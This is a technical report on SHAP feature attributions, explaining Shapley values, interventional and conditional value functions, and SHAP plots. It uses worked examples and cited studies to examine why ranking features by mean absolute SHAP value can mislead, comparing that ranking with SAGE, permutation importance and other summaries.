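# Limits of mean absolute SHAP values as a ranking of feature importance

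## How SHAP values become a ranking and a set of plots

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains a machine-learning model's prediction by dividing it among the model's inputs. Each input gets a signed number, its SHAP value. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method, which is based on a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953.

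A SHAP value concerns a single prediction. To find out which inputs matter to the model in general, people usually compute SHAP values for many predictions and average their absolute values for each input. Sorting the inputs by this mean absolute SHAP value produces a ranking of importance. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) write in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that the practice has become popular, especially in science. Scientists often train a model partly to learn about the subject they study, so a list of the inputs that matter is itself a result.

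### Models and features

In this report, a trained model is a function that takes a row of data and returns a number. The documentation of the SHAP software package uses a census table as an example. Each row describes one person, and each column, or feature, holds one fact about that person, such as age, level of education or type of employer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the function until its outputs fit a set of known answers, here whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year in the 1990s. After training, the function no longer changes, and it returns a prediction for any row it is given.

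The model in that example is a set of decision trees whose outputs add up to a score in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a high income to the chance of a low one. A score of zero means even chances. SHAP values have the same units as the model's output, so here they are in log-odds too.

A linear model hardly needs a separate explanation. It multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, so the coefficients show what each feature does. A model made of a thousand decision trees has no short list of coefficients. SHAP avoids this problem by comparing the model's output when a feature is known with its output when the feature is unknown.

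### The Shapley value

Shapley's rule is about sharing out a joint payoff. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. Suppose the profit is known for every possible group of employees. How much of it should go to one of them? A natural measure is the rise in profit when that employee joins a group, but the rise depends on who is already there. A second driver adds little to a firm with one van. Shapley's answer is to average the rise over all the groups the employee could join:

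$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ players, and $i$ is the player whose share $\phi_i$ we want. The sum runs over every group $S$ that leaves out $i$, including the empty group, and $|S|$ is the number of players in $S$. The function $v$ gives the payoff of any group, so the square bracket is the change in payoff when $i$ joins $S$. The exclamation mark means factorial ($3! = 3\times2\times1$, and $0!=1$).

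If all the players line up in random order, the fraction in front is the probability that the players ahead of $i$ are exactly the members of $S$. With three players, the empty group gets weight 1/3, each of the two one-player groups gets 1/6, and the group of both other players gets 1/3. The Shapley value is therefore the average rise in payoff when $i$ joins, over all the orders in which the players could arrive.

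SHAP applies the rule to a model by treating the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. The number of groups doubles with every added feature, and a model with 20 features has about a million, so for most models software estimates the sum. Kernel SHAP, for example, does this by weighted linear regression over sampled sets of features. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) presents a faster way to compute exact values for tree models. Its algorithm took 0.08 seconds to explain one prediction of a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features.

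### Value functions and background data

The formula still needs $v(S)$, the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. Most models cannot run on a row with missing values, so something has to replace the unknown features. The value function is the rule that determines what replaces them, and it thereby turns the model into a game. Two value functions are in common use.

The interventional value function keeps the known features at the values they have in the row under explanation and takes the unknown ones from other rows of data:

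$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_S$ is the row's own values of the features in $S$, $X_{\bar S}$ is values of all the other features drawn at random from the data, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those random values. For a 30-year-old in the census table, with only age in $S$, the computation takes a set of other people's rows, called the background data. It changes the age in each row to 30, leaves the other columns unchanged, runs the model on every altered row and averages the outputs.

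The conditional value function averages over a different set of inputs:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

The vertical bar means "given that". If $S$ again contains only age, the average now runs over people who really are 30, so it reflects the education and jobs that 30-year-olds tend to have. When $S$ contains many features, few or no rows match on all of them, so in practice analysts have to fit further models to estimate these averages.

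Chen and colleagues call the interventional version "marginal", and others call the conditional version "observational". "Interventional" refers to setting the model's inputs by hand, not to changing anything about the person the row describes.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional average, then approximated it by treating the features as independent to make the computation manageable. This approximation leads to the interventional form. That form is now more common in practice, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling from conditional distributions. If the features are independent, the two value functions are the same, because a person's age then gives no information about the other columns. Otherwise they generally lead to different SHAP values (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*), and researchers disagree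 about which to prefer.

The user chooses the background data. For tree models, the SHAP documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen rows, and the running time grows in proportion to their number. SHAP also has a mode that needs no separate background table, because it uses the trained model's record of how many training rows went down each branch. The background can also be a single reference row, which Hu and Wang (2023), in *Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information*, describe as useful to lenders, who must give reasons when they turn down a credit application. Interventional SHAP is the average of these single-reference explanations over all the background rows.

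Whichever of these value functions one uses, the SHAP values of a row obey an exact sum. When no feature is known, $v(\varnothing)$ is the average prediction, $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. When every feature is known, $v(N)$ is the row's own prediction, $f(x)$. Reveal the features one at a time, in any order, and the successive changes must add up to the gap between these two numbers. Averaging over orders does not disturb the total, so

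$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(x)=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

If the average score in the census model were −1 and one person's score were 0.5, that person's SHAP values would add up to 1.5. Each value is one feature's share of this difference, positive if the feature raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it.

### A two-feature model worked by hand

For a linear model with independent features, where feature $i$ has coefficient $w_i$, the SHAP value of feature $i$ is $w_i(x_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i])$, the coefficient times the feature's difference from its average. More generally, if a model is additive, meaning that it is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's interventional SHAP value is its own function minus that function's average and doesn't depend on the other features.

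They do enter when the model contains an interaction, that is, when the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The smallest useful example has two independent features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each equal to −1 or +1 with equal chance, and the model

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+b\,x_1x_2 .$$

The number $b$ sets the strength of the interaction. Both features average zero and so does their product, which makes the average prediction zero. There are four groups of features to evaluate:

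- With nothing known, $v(\varnothing)=0$.
- With only $x_1$ known, the unknown $x_2$ averages out and $v(\{1\})=x_1$.
- With only $x_2$ known, both terms still contain the unknown $x_1$, so $v(\{2\})=0$.
- With both known, $v(\{1,2\})=x_1+b\,x_1x_2$.

Two features can arrive in two orders, so each order has weight 1/2. Feature $x_1$ raises the output by $x_1$ if it comes first and by $x_1+b\,x_1x_2$ if it comes second. Feature $x_2$ adds nothing if it comes first and adds $b\,x_1x_2$ if it comes second. Averaging gives

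$$\phi_1=x_1\left(1+\frac{b\,x_2}{2}\right),\qquad \phi_2=\frac{b\,x_1x_2}{2}.$$

The term $x_1$ goes entirely to the first feature, and each feature receives half of the interaction $b\,x_1x_2$. With $b=1$ the four possible rows, all equally common, look like this:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Prediction | SHAP value of $x_1$ | SHAP value of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
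| −1 | +1 | −2 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

In every row the last two columns add up to the prediction, as they should when the average prediction is zero.

The equal split is a general property. Any model can be written as a sum of pieces: a constant, one piece for each feature, one for each pair, and so on up to a piece that involves all the features. Hu and Wang prove that, with independent features, interventional SHAP divides each piece evenly among the features in it. Each feature in a pairwise interaction gets half of it, and each feature in a three-way interaction gets a third. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) show in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that the division is also even for the conditional value function, although the pieces are different.

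The pieces can differ from the terms in the formula. For independent features, a pairwise piece must average zero over each of its two features, and $x_1x_2$ does so here only because both features average zero. If $x_2$ instead took the values 0 and 1 and averaged 1/2, the product would break into $x_1/2$ plus $x_1(x_2-1/2)$. The first part depends only on $x_1$ and is attributed entirely to it. Only the second part is an interaction, and it is split between the two features.

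Correlation between the features also changes the pieces. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2022) uses the model $x_1+x_2+2x_1x_2$ as an example, where both features have mean zero and variance one. The interventional SHAP value of the first feature is $x_1+x_1x_2-r$, where $r$ is the features' correlation. The feature still receives half of the interaction piece, but the pieces now contain constants that depend on $r$.

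SHAP can also report the interaction separately. The 2018 paper on tree models defines SHAP interaction values, which form a table with a row and a column for every feature. Each pair's interaction is split equally between two cells, and the rest of a feature's SHAP value goes on the diagonal as its main effect. For the two-feature model, the diagonal entries are $x_1$ and 0, and the two off-diagonal entries are both $b\,x_1x_2/2$. Each row sums to that feature's ordinary SHAP value.

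### The mean absolute SHAP value

Suppose now that we have SHAP values for $n$ rows of data, and write $\phi_i(x^{(k)})$ for the value of feature $i$ in row $k$. The mean absolute SHAP value of the feature is

$$I_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_i(x^{(k)})\bigr| .$$

The vertical bars remove the sign, so the score measures the average size of the feature's contribution, whether it pushes the prediction up or down. The score is in the same units as the prediction. We average over the rows whose predictions we are explaining. These can differ from the background rows, though analysts often take both from the same table.

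The ranking uses absolute values because a plain average would be useless for ranking. In the table above, the four SHAP values of $x_1$ add up to zero, and so do the four values of $x_2$. Each feature's SHAP values also average to zero in any model with independent features if the explained rows and the background rows come from the same population. In that case, the average of $v(S)$ over all rows equals the average prediction for every group $S$, so every difference in Shapley's formula averages to zero.

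With the signs removed, $x_1$ scores $(1.5+0.5+1.5+0.5)/4=1$ and $x_2$ scores 0.5. The ranking puts $x_1$ first. For other values of $b$, the size of $\phi_1$ is $|1+b/2|$ in half the rows and $|1-b/2|$ in the other half, which gives

$$I_1=\max\left(1,\frac{|b|}{2}\right),\qquad I_2=\frac{|b|}{2}.$$

When $b$ is between −2 and 2, the score of $x_1$ stays at 1, while the score of $x_2$ rises with the strength of the interaction. When $|b| \geq 2$, the two scores are equal.

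### Bar, beeswarm and dependence plots

The SHAP package draws the ranking as a bar chart. According to the documentation of SHAP's *bar plot*, the chart has one horizontal bar per feature, whose length is the feature's mean absolute SHAP value over all the rows that the user supplies. The longest bar is at the top, and the chart shows at most ten bars unless the user asks for more. Colour does not show the feature's values. The same command can draw separate bars for subgroups, such as men and women in the census data. If the user supplies only one row, the bars show that row's signed SHAP values and can point left or right.

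A beeswarm plot gives each feature a horizontal line of dots, with one dot for each row of data. A dot's horizontal position is the feature's SHAP value in that row, with negative values to the left of zero and positive values to the right, according to the documentation of SHAP's *beeswarm plot*. Dots pile up where many rows have similar SHAP values, so a thick part of the line marks a common value. A dot's height within its line has no other meaning. Its colour shows the feature's own value, by default from blue for low to red for high. In the census example, age is at the top, and the blue dots on the left side of its line represent young people whose age lowers their predicted chance of a high income.

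By default, the beeswarm plot also orders its lines from top to bottom by mean absolute SHAP value, so it normally lists the features in the same sequence as the bar chart. Users can choose another order, such as by each feature's largest absolute SHAP value in any row. Older papers call the beeswarm a "summary plot". In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) print the two charts side by side for a mortality risk model they trained on 14,407 people and 79 features.

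For the two-feature model with $b=1$, the bar chart has a bar of length 1 for $x_1$ above a bar of length 0.5 for $x_2$. In the beeswarm plot, the line for $x_1$ has blue piles of dots at −1.5 and −0.5 and red piles at 0.5 and 1.5. The line for $x_2$ has two piles, at −0.5 and 0.5, each half blue and half red.

A dependence plot, which the package calls a scatter plot, shows one feature. The horizontal axis is the feature's value and the vertical axis is its SHAP value, with one dot per row. The documentation of SHAP's *scatter plot* shows the plot for age in the census model, where the predicted chance of a high income climbs steeply between 20 and 40. A pale grey histogram along the bottom shows how many rows have each value. If a feature has only a few distinct values, the package shifts the dots slightly sideways at random so they don't hide one another. Grey ticks along the vertical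 axis mark rows where the feature's value is missing.

People of the same age can have different SHAP values for age, so the dots spread out vertically. The documentation attributes this spread to interactions. In an additive model, every row with the same age would have the same SHAP value for age, and the dots would trace a single curve. To look for a feature that interacts with age, the user can colour the dots by a second feature, or let the package pick the one that seems to interact most strongly with age. In the census model, colouring the dots by education shows that 20-year-olds with more schooling have lower SHAP values for age than those with less.

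The dots in the dependence plot for $x_1$ in the two-feature model form two columns, with heights 0.5 and 1.5 at $x_1=+1$ and −1.5 and −0.5 at $x_1=-1$. Colouring by $x_2$ separates the two heights in each column, since rows with $x_2=+1$ are the higher dots on the right and the lower dots on the left. The plot for $x_2$ has dots at −0.5 and 0.5 in both columns, and colouring by $x_1$ separates them.

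## The case for ranking features by mean absolute SHAP value

In their 2018 paper on tree models, Lundberg and colleagues used the mean absolute SHAP value to measure how important a feature is to a model as a whole. They argued that it was more reliable than two scores that tree software commonly reported, and sorted the features in their beeswarm plot by it. A year later, in *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg and colleagues extended the argument and tested the ranking on simulated data. Their case starts from a theorem about the SHAP values of a single row.

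### The uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee consider explanations that consist of a baseline and one number per feature:

$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is known and 0 if it is unknown. The explanation is a sum even when the model is not. Several older methods produce explanations of this kind, including LIME, which fits a small linear model around one prediction. Lundberg and Lee want the numbers $\phi_i$ to have three properties:

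- **Local accuracy:** when every feature is known, the explanation equals the model's prediction. This is the exact sum from the previous section.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input gets a value of zero. The 2019 paper words this differently: a feature gets zero if knowing it never changes $v(S)$.
- **Consistency:** if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, or the same, whatever else is known, the feature's value must not fall.

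In symbols, let $v$ and $v'$ be the value functions of the old and new models for the same row. Consistency means that

$$v'(S\cup\{i\})-v'(S)\;\ge\; v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\ \text{ for every } S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \phi'_i\ge\phi_i .$$

Lundberg and Lee adapt a 1985 result in game theory to prove that only the Shapley values have all three properties. Any other method of this form must therefore sometimes violate local accuracy or consistency.

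The theorem takes the value function as given. Interventional and conditional SHAP both satisfy the axioms, each for its own value function. Sarpong and Commey say the choice of value function is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution.

### How gain breaks consistency

Older importance scores for trees lack consistency. The most common is gain, the total reduction in training loss from all the splits that use a feature. The 2018 paper tests gain on two small trees that predict a risk score from fever and cough. Model A returns 80 for a person with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Model B returns the same, plus 10 for anyone with a cough. All four combinations of symptoms are equally common, and the predictions are exactly right.

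Cough matters more in Model B than in Model A, so the training algorithm splits on cough first in Model B, while it splits on fever first in Model A. If the loss is mean squared error, the fever split in Model A lowers it from 1,200 to 800, and the cough split removes the remaining 800. In Model B, the cough split lowers the loss from 1,425 to 800, and the fever split removes the rest. Cough's gain is therefore lower in Model B (625) than in Model A (800), although Model B relies on cough more.

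The table compares gain with the mean absolute SHAP value and permutation importance, which is the rise in a model's error when an analyst shuffles one feature's column.

| Score | Fever, Model A | Cough, Model A | Fever, Model B | Cough, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Permutation importance | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 2,050 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |

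Gain goes wrong because it credits features only in the order of the splits. Fever and cough interact, and gain credits their interaction to the feature that is split on last. Shapley's formula averages over both orders. The Saabas method, an older way to explain single predictions by following a row down the tree, has the same fault as gain. For a person with both symptoms, its value for cough falls from 40 in Model A to 25 in Model B, while the SHAP value rises from 30 to 35.

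The 2018 paper also reports a small user study. The researchers showed 34 people Model A and asked them to divide a 60-point rise in risk between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which is what SHAP gives. The study supports how SHAP divides credit within one prediction of a very simple model, but it isn't evidence about how to combine SHAP values from many rows.

### From signed values to a score

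The SHAP values of cough for the four kinds of people in Model B are 35, 15, −35 and −15. They average to zero, as SHAP values generally do when the features are independent. The mean of their absolute values is 25, which means that cough moves the prediction up or down by an average of 25 points of risk.

One advantage of the score is that it is in points of risk, whereas gain and permutation importance are here in squared points, which are hard to relate to a prediction. SHAP values also put features with different units, such as years and millimetres of mercury, on one scale. In the mortality model of the 2019 paper, being a man rather than a woman adds about 0.6 to the logarithm of the predicted death rate, which Lundberg and colleagues translated into about seven more years of age. An analyst can also compute the score without knowing outcomes, for example for new customers whose loans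 have not yet come due.

The 2019 paper tests the ranking in a simulation. The researchers generated data with 200 independent features, only some of which affected the outcome, through strong three-way interactions. They trained either a single tree or an ensemble of ten trees and ranked the features. If k features affected the outcome, they counted how many of those appeared in the top k. In every setting, ranking by mean absolute SHAP value recovered more of these features, averaged over 1,000 simulated datasets, than ranking by gain or permutation importance. The researchers suggest that permutation importance missed some high-order interactions. This is direct evidence that the ranking can find the right features, but independent features are the easiest case for SHAP, and features in real tables are rarely independent.

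### Additive models

For additive models the defenders have a stronger argument, because here interventional SHAP recovers the model exactly. Suppose that

$$f(x)=c+g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2)+\dots+g_d(x_d).$$

If feature $i$ goes from unknown to known, its own term changes from its average, $\mathbb{E}[g_i(X_i)]$, to its actual value, $g_i(x_i)$. The other terms stay the same. So the bracket in Shapley's formula is identical for every group $S$, and since the weights add up to one,

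$$\phi_i(x)=g_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}[g_i(X_i)].$$

The proof doesn't require independent features, because the interventional value function draws the unknown features without regard to the known ones. With conditional SHAP, the proof would fail for correlated features, since learning one feature's value would change the expected value of the other terms.

In an additive model, the mean absolute SHAP value of a feature is the average distance of its term from that term's average. For a linear model, this is the size of the coefficient times the feature's mean absolute deviation. Ranking features by this product is better than ranking them by coefficients alone, because coefficients depend on the units of measurement. If an analyst records income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, the coefficient grows a thousandfold but the SHAP values stay the same.

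Even a large ensemble of one-split trees is additive, because each tree uses only one feature. For other models, Enouen and Liu (2025) propose in *INSTASHAP* to train an additive model on the same data and check whether it matches the original model's accuracy or reproduces its predictions. If it does, they consider SHAP generally trustworthy for that dataset. Reproducing the predictions is more convincing, because two equally accurate models can work differently. Enouen and Liu report that additive models, sometimes with pairwise interactions, often match the best accuracy on tabular data, but they found a large gap on a bird-recognition task with images.

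Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that interventional SHAP values narrow down how a decision tree behaves if its depth is limited, but not if trees can be arbitrarily deep.

### What averaging does to the axioms

The uniqueness theorem applies to the SHAP values in each row. The 2019 paper goes further and describes the average of their absolute values over a dataset as a global measure "that retains the theoretical guarantees of SHAP values". Only one of the three guarantees carries over to this average: a feature with a SHAP value of zero in every row also has an average of zero.

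Local accuracy does not carry over to the averaged scores. In the two-feature model of the previous section, with $b=1$, the scores of 1 and 0.5 add up to 1.5, but the mean absolute difference between a prediction and the average prediction is only 1. The sum of the scores is larger because in some rows the two SHAP values have opposite signs and partly cancel, while their absolute values do not.

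The consistency axiom applies to signed SHAP values. If a change to the model increases a feature's contribution in some row, its SHAP value might rise from −3 to −1, as the axiom requires, but its absolute value would fall from 3 to 1. The fever and cough example gave the right result, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that every example will.

The axioms also don't justify averaging absolute values rather than, say, squares. Consider an additive model with two independent features. The first has a SHAP value of +1 or −1 in every row. The second has a value of 9.5 in one row out of twenty and −0.5 in the rest. Their mean absolute values are 1 and 0.95, so the first feature ranks higher. Their mean squares are 1 and 4.75, which reverses the order. In this model, the mean squares also add up to the variance of the predictions. The mean absolute value has practical advantages, since it is easier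 to read and less sensitive to rare large effects.

Lundberg and Lee later described the practice more cautiously, writing with Ian Covert that researchers had applied SHAP to global importance only "heuristically" (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020, *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*).

### Use by the model and value for prediction

That paper also identifies a more important limit. The mean absolute SHAP value is calculated from the model and its inputs, without the true outcomes. It therefore measures how much the model uses a feature, but not whether using it makes the predictions more accurate.

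To measure accuracy, Covert and colleagues propose a score called SAGE (Shapley additive global importance). It applies Shapley's formula to a different payoff, the reduction in the model's average loss:

$$v_f(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing,Y)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S),Y)\bigr]$$

$Y$ is the true outcome, $\ell$ is the loss, such as squared error, and $f_S(X_S)$ is the model's average output when only the features in $S$ are known. $f_\varnothing$ is the model's overall average output, used when no features are known. There is one game for the whole dataset, so the axioms apply directly to the global scores. The scores add up to the total reduction in loss, and each score is the plain average of that feature's SHAP values for the loss across all rows. Absolute values are unnecessary because the sign is informative, with a negative score meaning that the feature makes the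 predictions worse.

Permutation importance also measures accuracy, but it removes one feature at a time while all the others remain. SAGE averages over all groups of known features, so it accounts more fully for interactions. On five datasets, Covert and colleagues retrained models on thousands of random groups of features and checked whether the groups' total importance predicted the models' performance. On a bank marketing dataset, the correlation was 0.994 for SAGE and 0.992 for permutation importance, and the two were similarly close on the other four datasets. The comparison did not include the mean absolute SHAP value.

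An overfitted model shows how far use and predictive value can diverge. Suppose the outcome is $y=x_1+0.3\,x_2$ plus random noise, and a third feature, $x_3$, is irrelevant. All three features are independent and equal to −1 or +1 with equal chance. In a small training sample $x_3$ happened to go along with the outcome, so the trained model is $f=x_1+0.3\,x_2+0.5\,x_3$. On new data with squared-error loss, the scores are:

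| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP value | Permutation importance | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| $x_3$ | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |

The mean absolute SHAP value ranks the irrelevant $x_3$ above the useful $x_2$. Shuffling $x_3$ does not change the error on new data, because the shuffled column is as uninformative as the original, and the negative SAGE value reflects the harm the feature does. An analyst who computed the two loss-based scores on the training rows would miss this, because $x_3$ was associated with the outcome in those rows.

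Lundberg and colleagues found a similar divergence in hospital data, caused by changing conditions rather than overfitting. They trained a model on one year of records to predict how long procedures would take, then ran it on records from the next three years. One feature marked operations for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. SHAP values of the loss showed that this feature improved the predictions at first, then helped less and less, and by the end made them worse. New equipment and staffing had shortened these operations. The model still used the feature as before, so SHAP values of its predictions alone could not have revealed the problem.

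Rankings can also disagree for other reasons. Wang, Mao and colleagues, in *A Model Explanation Framework Aligning Shapley Contributions and Permutation Feature Importance*, trained a tree ensemble on 1,470 employee records to predict who would leave the company. Satisfaction with the working environment ranked second of 52 features by permutation importance and third by interventional SHAP, but 27th when they ran SHAP in the mode that uses the training counts stored in the trees. Only four features appeared in both the permutation and the interventional top ten. Wang and colleagues treat the permutation ranking as the truth and attribute the low rank mainly to correlated features. But the correlations they report between low environment satisfaction and the job roles they say were credited in its place are below 0.02, too weak to explain much. Their comparison shows that the choice of score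 and SHAP mode matters, but it can't establish which ranking is right, because the scores measure different things.

Defenders also give this answer to the overfitting example. Covert and colleagues distinguish a function's sensitivity to its inputs from its performance, and the mean absolute SHAP value is right about sensitivity in the example, because changing $x_3$ moves the prediction more than changing $x_2$. A bank that wants to know what drives its credit scores needs to know about a feature like $x_3$, whether or not it improves accuracy.

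The answer helps scientists less if they read the ranking as a finding about the world, because for them $x_3$ is a mistake. They also need the model to be accurate. Covert and colleagues prove that one sensitivity measure, which uses Shapley's formula to divide the variance of the predictions among the features, equals SAGE under squared-error loss if the model always predicts the true average outcome for its inputs. An overfitted model does not meet that condition.

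## The case for showing several summaries of each feature

Even for an analyst who only wants to know how much a model uses each feature, the ranking is limited because it reduces thousands of SHAP values per feature to one average. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021), co-written by SHAP's co-creator Scott Lundberg, argues that developers should see other summaries of the same values beside it. The paper calls the usual ranking "makeshift" but recommends adding to it rather than replacing it.

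Mean absolute SHAP values share the limits of averages in general. A few outliers can change a mean a great deal, and what is true on average may be false for a particular row. An average can also hide how a model treats a small group, such as older patients, which matters when people use explanations to check a model for unfairness.

In the summer of 2020 the researchers interviewed ten machine-learning developers about their use of explanation tools. They had not planned to ask about the ranking in particular, but all ten developers used it. The developers used it to get an overall sense of a model, check that the top features were the ones they expected, choose features for closer study and explain models to other people. They also knew it had weaknesses. One called ranking features a "somewhat arbitrary way to do things", though still a useful check that a model relied on reasonable features.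 Some pointed out that the mean undervalues rare features that have a large influence when present.

### Four statistics

Okeson and colleagues compare four statistics, each of which gives its own ranking:

- **Mean absolute value:** the usual score.
- **Range:** the feature's highest SHAP value in any row minus its lowest, with the signs kept.
- **Typical range:** the 95th percentile of the feature's SHAP values minus the 5th percentile.
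- **Frequency in the top three:** the share of rows in which the feature's absolute SHAP value is among the three largest.

They acknowledge that the percentiles and the number three are arbitrary choices.

A small additive model shows how far the four can disagree. Suppose a yes-or-no feature is present in a share $p$ of the rows and adds $w$ to the prediction when it is present, with $w$ positive. Its SHAP value is $w(1-p)$ in the rows that have it and $-wp$ in the others, so the mean absolute value is

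$$I=p\cdot w(1-p)+(1-p)\cdot wp=2wp(1-p).$$

The range is $w$, no matter how rare the feature is. The typical range is also $w$ if $p$ is between 5% and 95%, but outside those limits it is zero. The table compares three independent features of this kind. Because there are only three features, the last column gives the share of rows in which each has the largest absolute SHAP value, rather than the share in which it ranks in the top three.

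| Feature | Present in | Effect $w$ | Mean absolute value | Range | Typical range | Largest in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% of rows | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 89% of rows |
| B | 10% of rows | 1.5 | 0.27 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 10% of rows |
| C | 1% of rows | 5 | 0.10 | 5 | 0 | 1% of rows |

The usual ranking puts B first, although A moves the prediction more than B in nine rows out of ten. It puts C last, although C has by far the biggest effect on the few rows that have it. Ranking by range puts C first, but a single row can determine a feature's range. Adding rows can widen the range but not narrow it, so ranges from tables of different sizes are not comparable.

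### Results for income and mortality

Okeson and colleagues found both patterns in a model they trained on the census data. Capital gain ranked third, with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.73, but it was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week had a lower mean, 0.43, but was among the top three for 34% of people.

Very large values in a minority of rows can give a feature a higher mean absolute SHAP value than another feature that has a larger effect in most rows. If a feature had an absolute SHAP value of 2.85 in 20% of rows and 0.2 in the rest, its mean would be 0.73. A second feature with a value of 0.43 in every row would have a lower mean but a larger effect in the other 80% of rows.

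Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute SHAP value but second by range, because a few people in the data had unusually high losses. Okeson and colleagues suggest that a developer who noticed this should check whether the extreme values were errors or a real pattern.

They also trained a model of mortality risk on data from a long-running health survey. The SHAP values for red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count ranked high by typical range. The white cell count therefore seems to matter for a substantial group of people, while a few outliers may account for the red cell count's large range.

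### Rare features with large effects

Lundberg and colleagues raised the problem in 2019, writing that a single number conflates the size of an effect with how common it is. In the beeswarm plot for their mortality model, many medical tests had long tails to the right, made up of a few people whose results greatly raised their predicted risk. The plot had no similar tails to the left for rare results that greatly lowered the risk. A test near the bottom of the ranking could therefore be the main reason for one patient's high score.

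The documentation of SHAP's beeswarm plot recommends sorting features by their largest absolute SHAP value to find those with high impact on individual people. For the three features above, this gives the order C, B, A. This order is usually close to the order by range, because a feature with SHAP values on both sides of zero has a range between one and two times its largest absolute value. Both orders are equally sensitive to a single row.

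The mean of the squared SHAP values is less extreme. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) lists this mean and the mean absolute value as the two most common global summaries. Squaring favours the feature with rare large effects, as in the previous section's example, but here the margin is small, with scores of 0.04 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.25 for C.

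Another approach is to leave out the rows in which a feature is inactive. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) did this in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, a study of reward models, which score chatbot responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. They trained a small neural network to predict how reliably a reward model would pick the response that people had preferred out of a pair. They then computed SHAP values for the network's inputs, which were mainly differences between the two responses, along with facts about the users.

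They found the mean absolute value "inappropriate for evaluating features that are rarely active", and added a score called the harmonic mean rank. In every pair where a feature is active, they ranked it against the other features by absolute SHAP value. If $r_k$ is its rank in pair $k$, and it is active in $m$ pairs, then

$$H=\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{1}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

The two responses differed on a moderation flag in only 0.57% of pairs. For pairs that the reward model had seen in training, the flag's mean absolute SHAP value rounded to 0.00, but its harmonic mean rank was 2.83 (a lower rank means a more important feature). Full compliance with the user's request had a similar harmonic mean rank, 2.96, but a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.07. The responses differed on compliance in 35% of pairs, so the gap between the features' mean absolute values comes largely from how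 often the responses differ on each one.

The harmonic mean gives most weight to a feature's best ranks. A feature that comes first in a third of its pairs and hundredth in the rest scores about 2.9, so a score near 3 does not mean that the feature usually comes third. Readers also need to see the feature's frequency beside the score, and Verhoeven and colleagues report that frequency.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) gives some experimental support for separating activity from importance. Its features are patterns that researchers extract from the internal activity of a language model, and many of them are inactive in any given sentence. The experiment switched features off in 100 sentences and compared the effects with each sentence's own SHAP values and with SHAP values averaged over many examples. The sentence's own values ranked the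 features' importance better when the candidates included inactive features. Among active features, this advantage disappeared, although the sentence's own values still indicated the direction of effects better. Averages may rank features well enough once an analyst knows which ones are active. The finding is less relevant to features such as age, which have a value in every row.

Evidence from text classifiers is less direct because it comes from explanations produced by a method called Anchor, not by SHAP. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) compares four ways of combining these explanations of single documents into a list of important terms, and the plain average did worst.

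### Splitting the rows into groups

An analyst can also compute the mean absolute value separately for different groups of rows. SHAP's bar plot can draw separate bars for groups that the user names, such as men and women, or choose groups automatically by fitting a decision tree that separates the rows according to their SHAP values. With two groups in the census data, the tree separates people with low capital gains from people with high ones. The chart then shows that capital gain affects predictions differently for a minority, which an analyst would otherwise have to infer from the gap between its mean and how often it ranks in the top three.

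Subgroup bars need careful reading because the SHAP values still measure distance from the average prediction for everyone. In an additive model, the SHAP value of sex is the same nonzero number for every woman. A long bar for sex in the women's chart would then mean that being a woman moves the prediction away from the overall average, even though sex does not help the model tell one woman from another.

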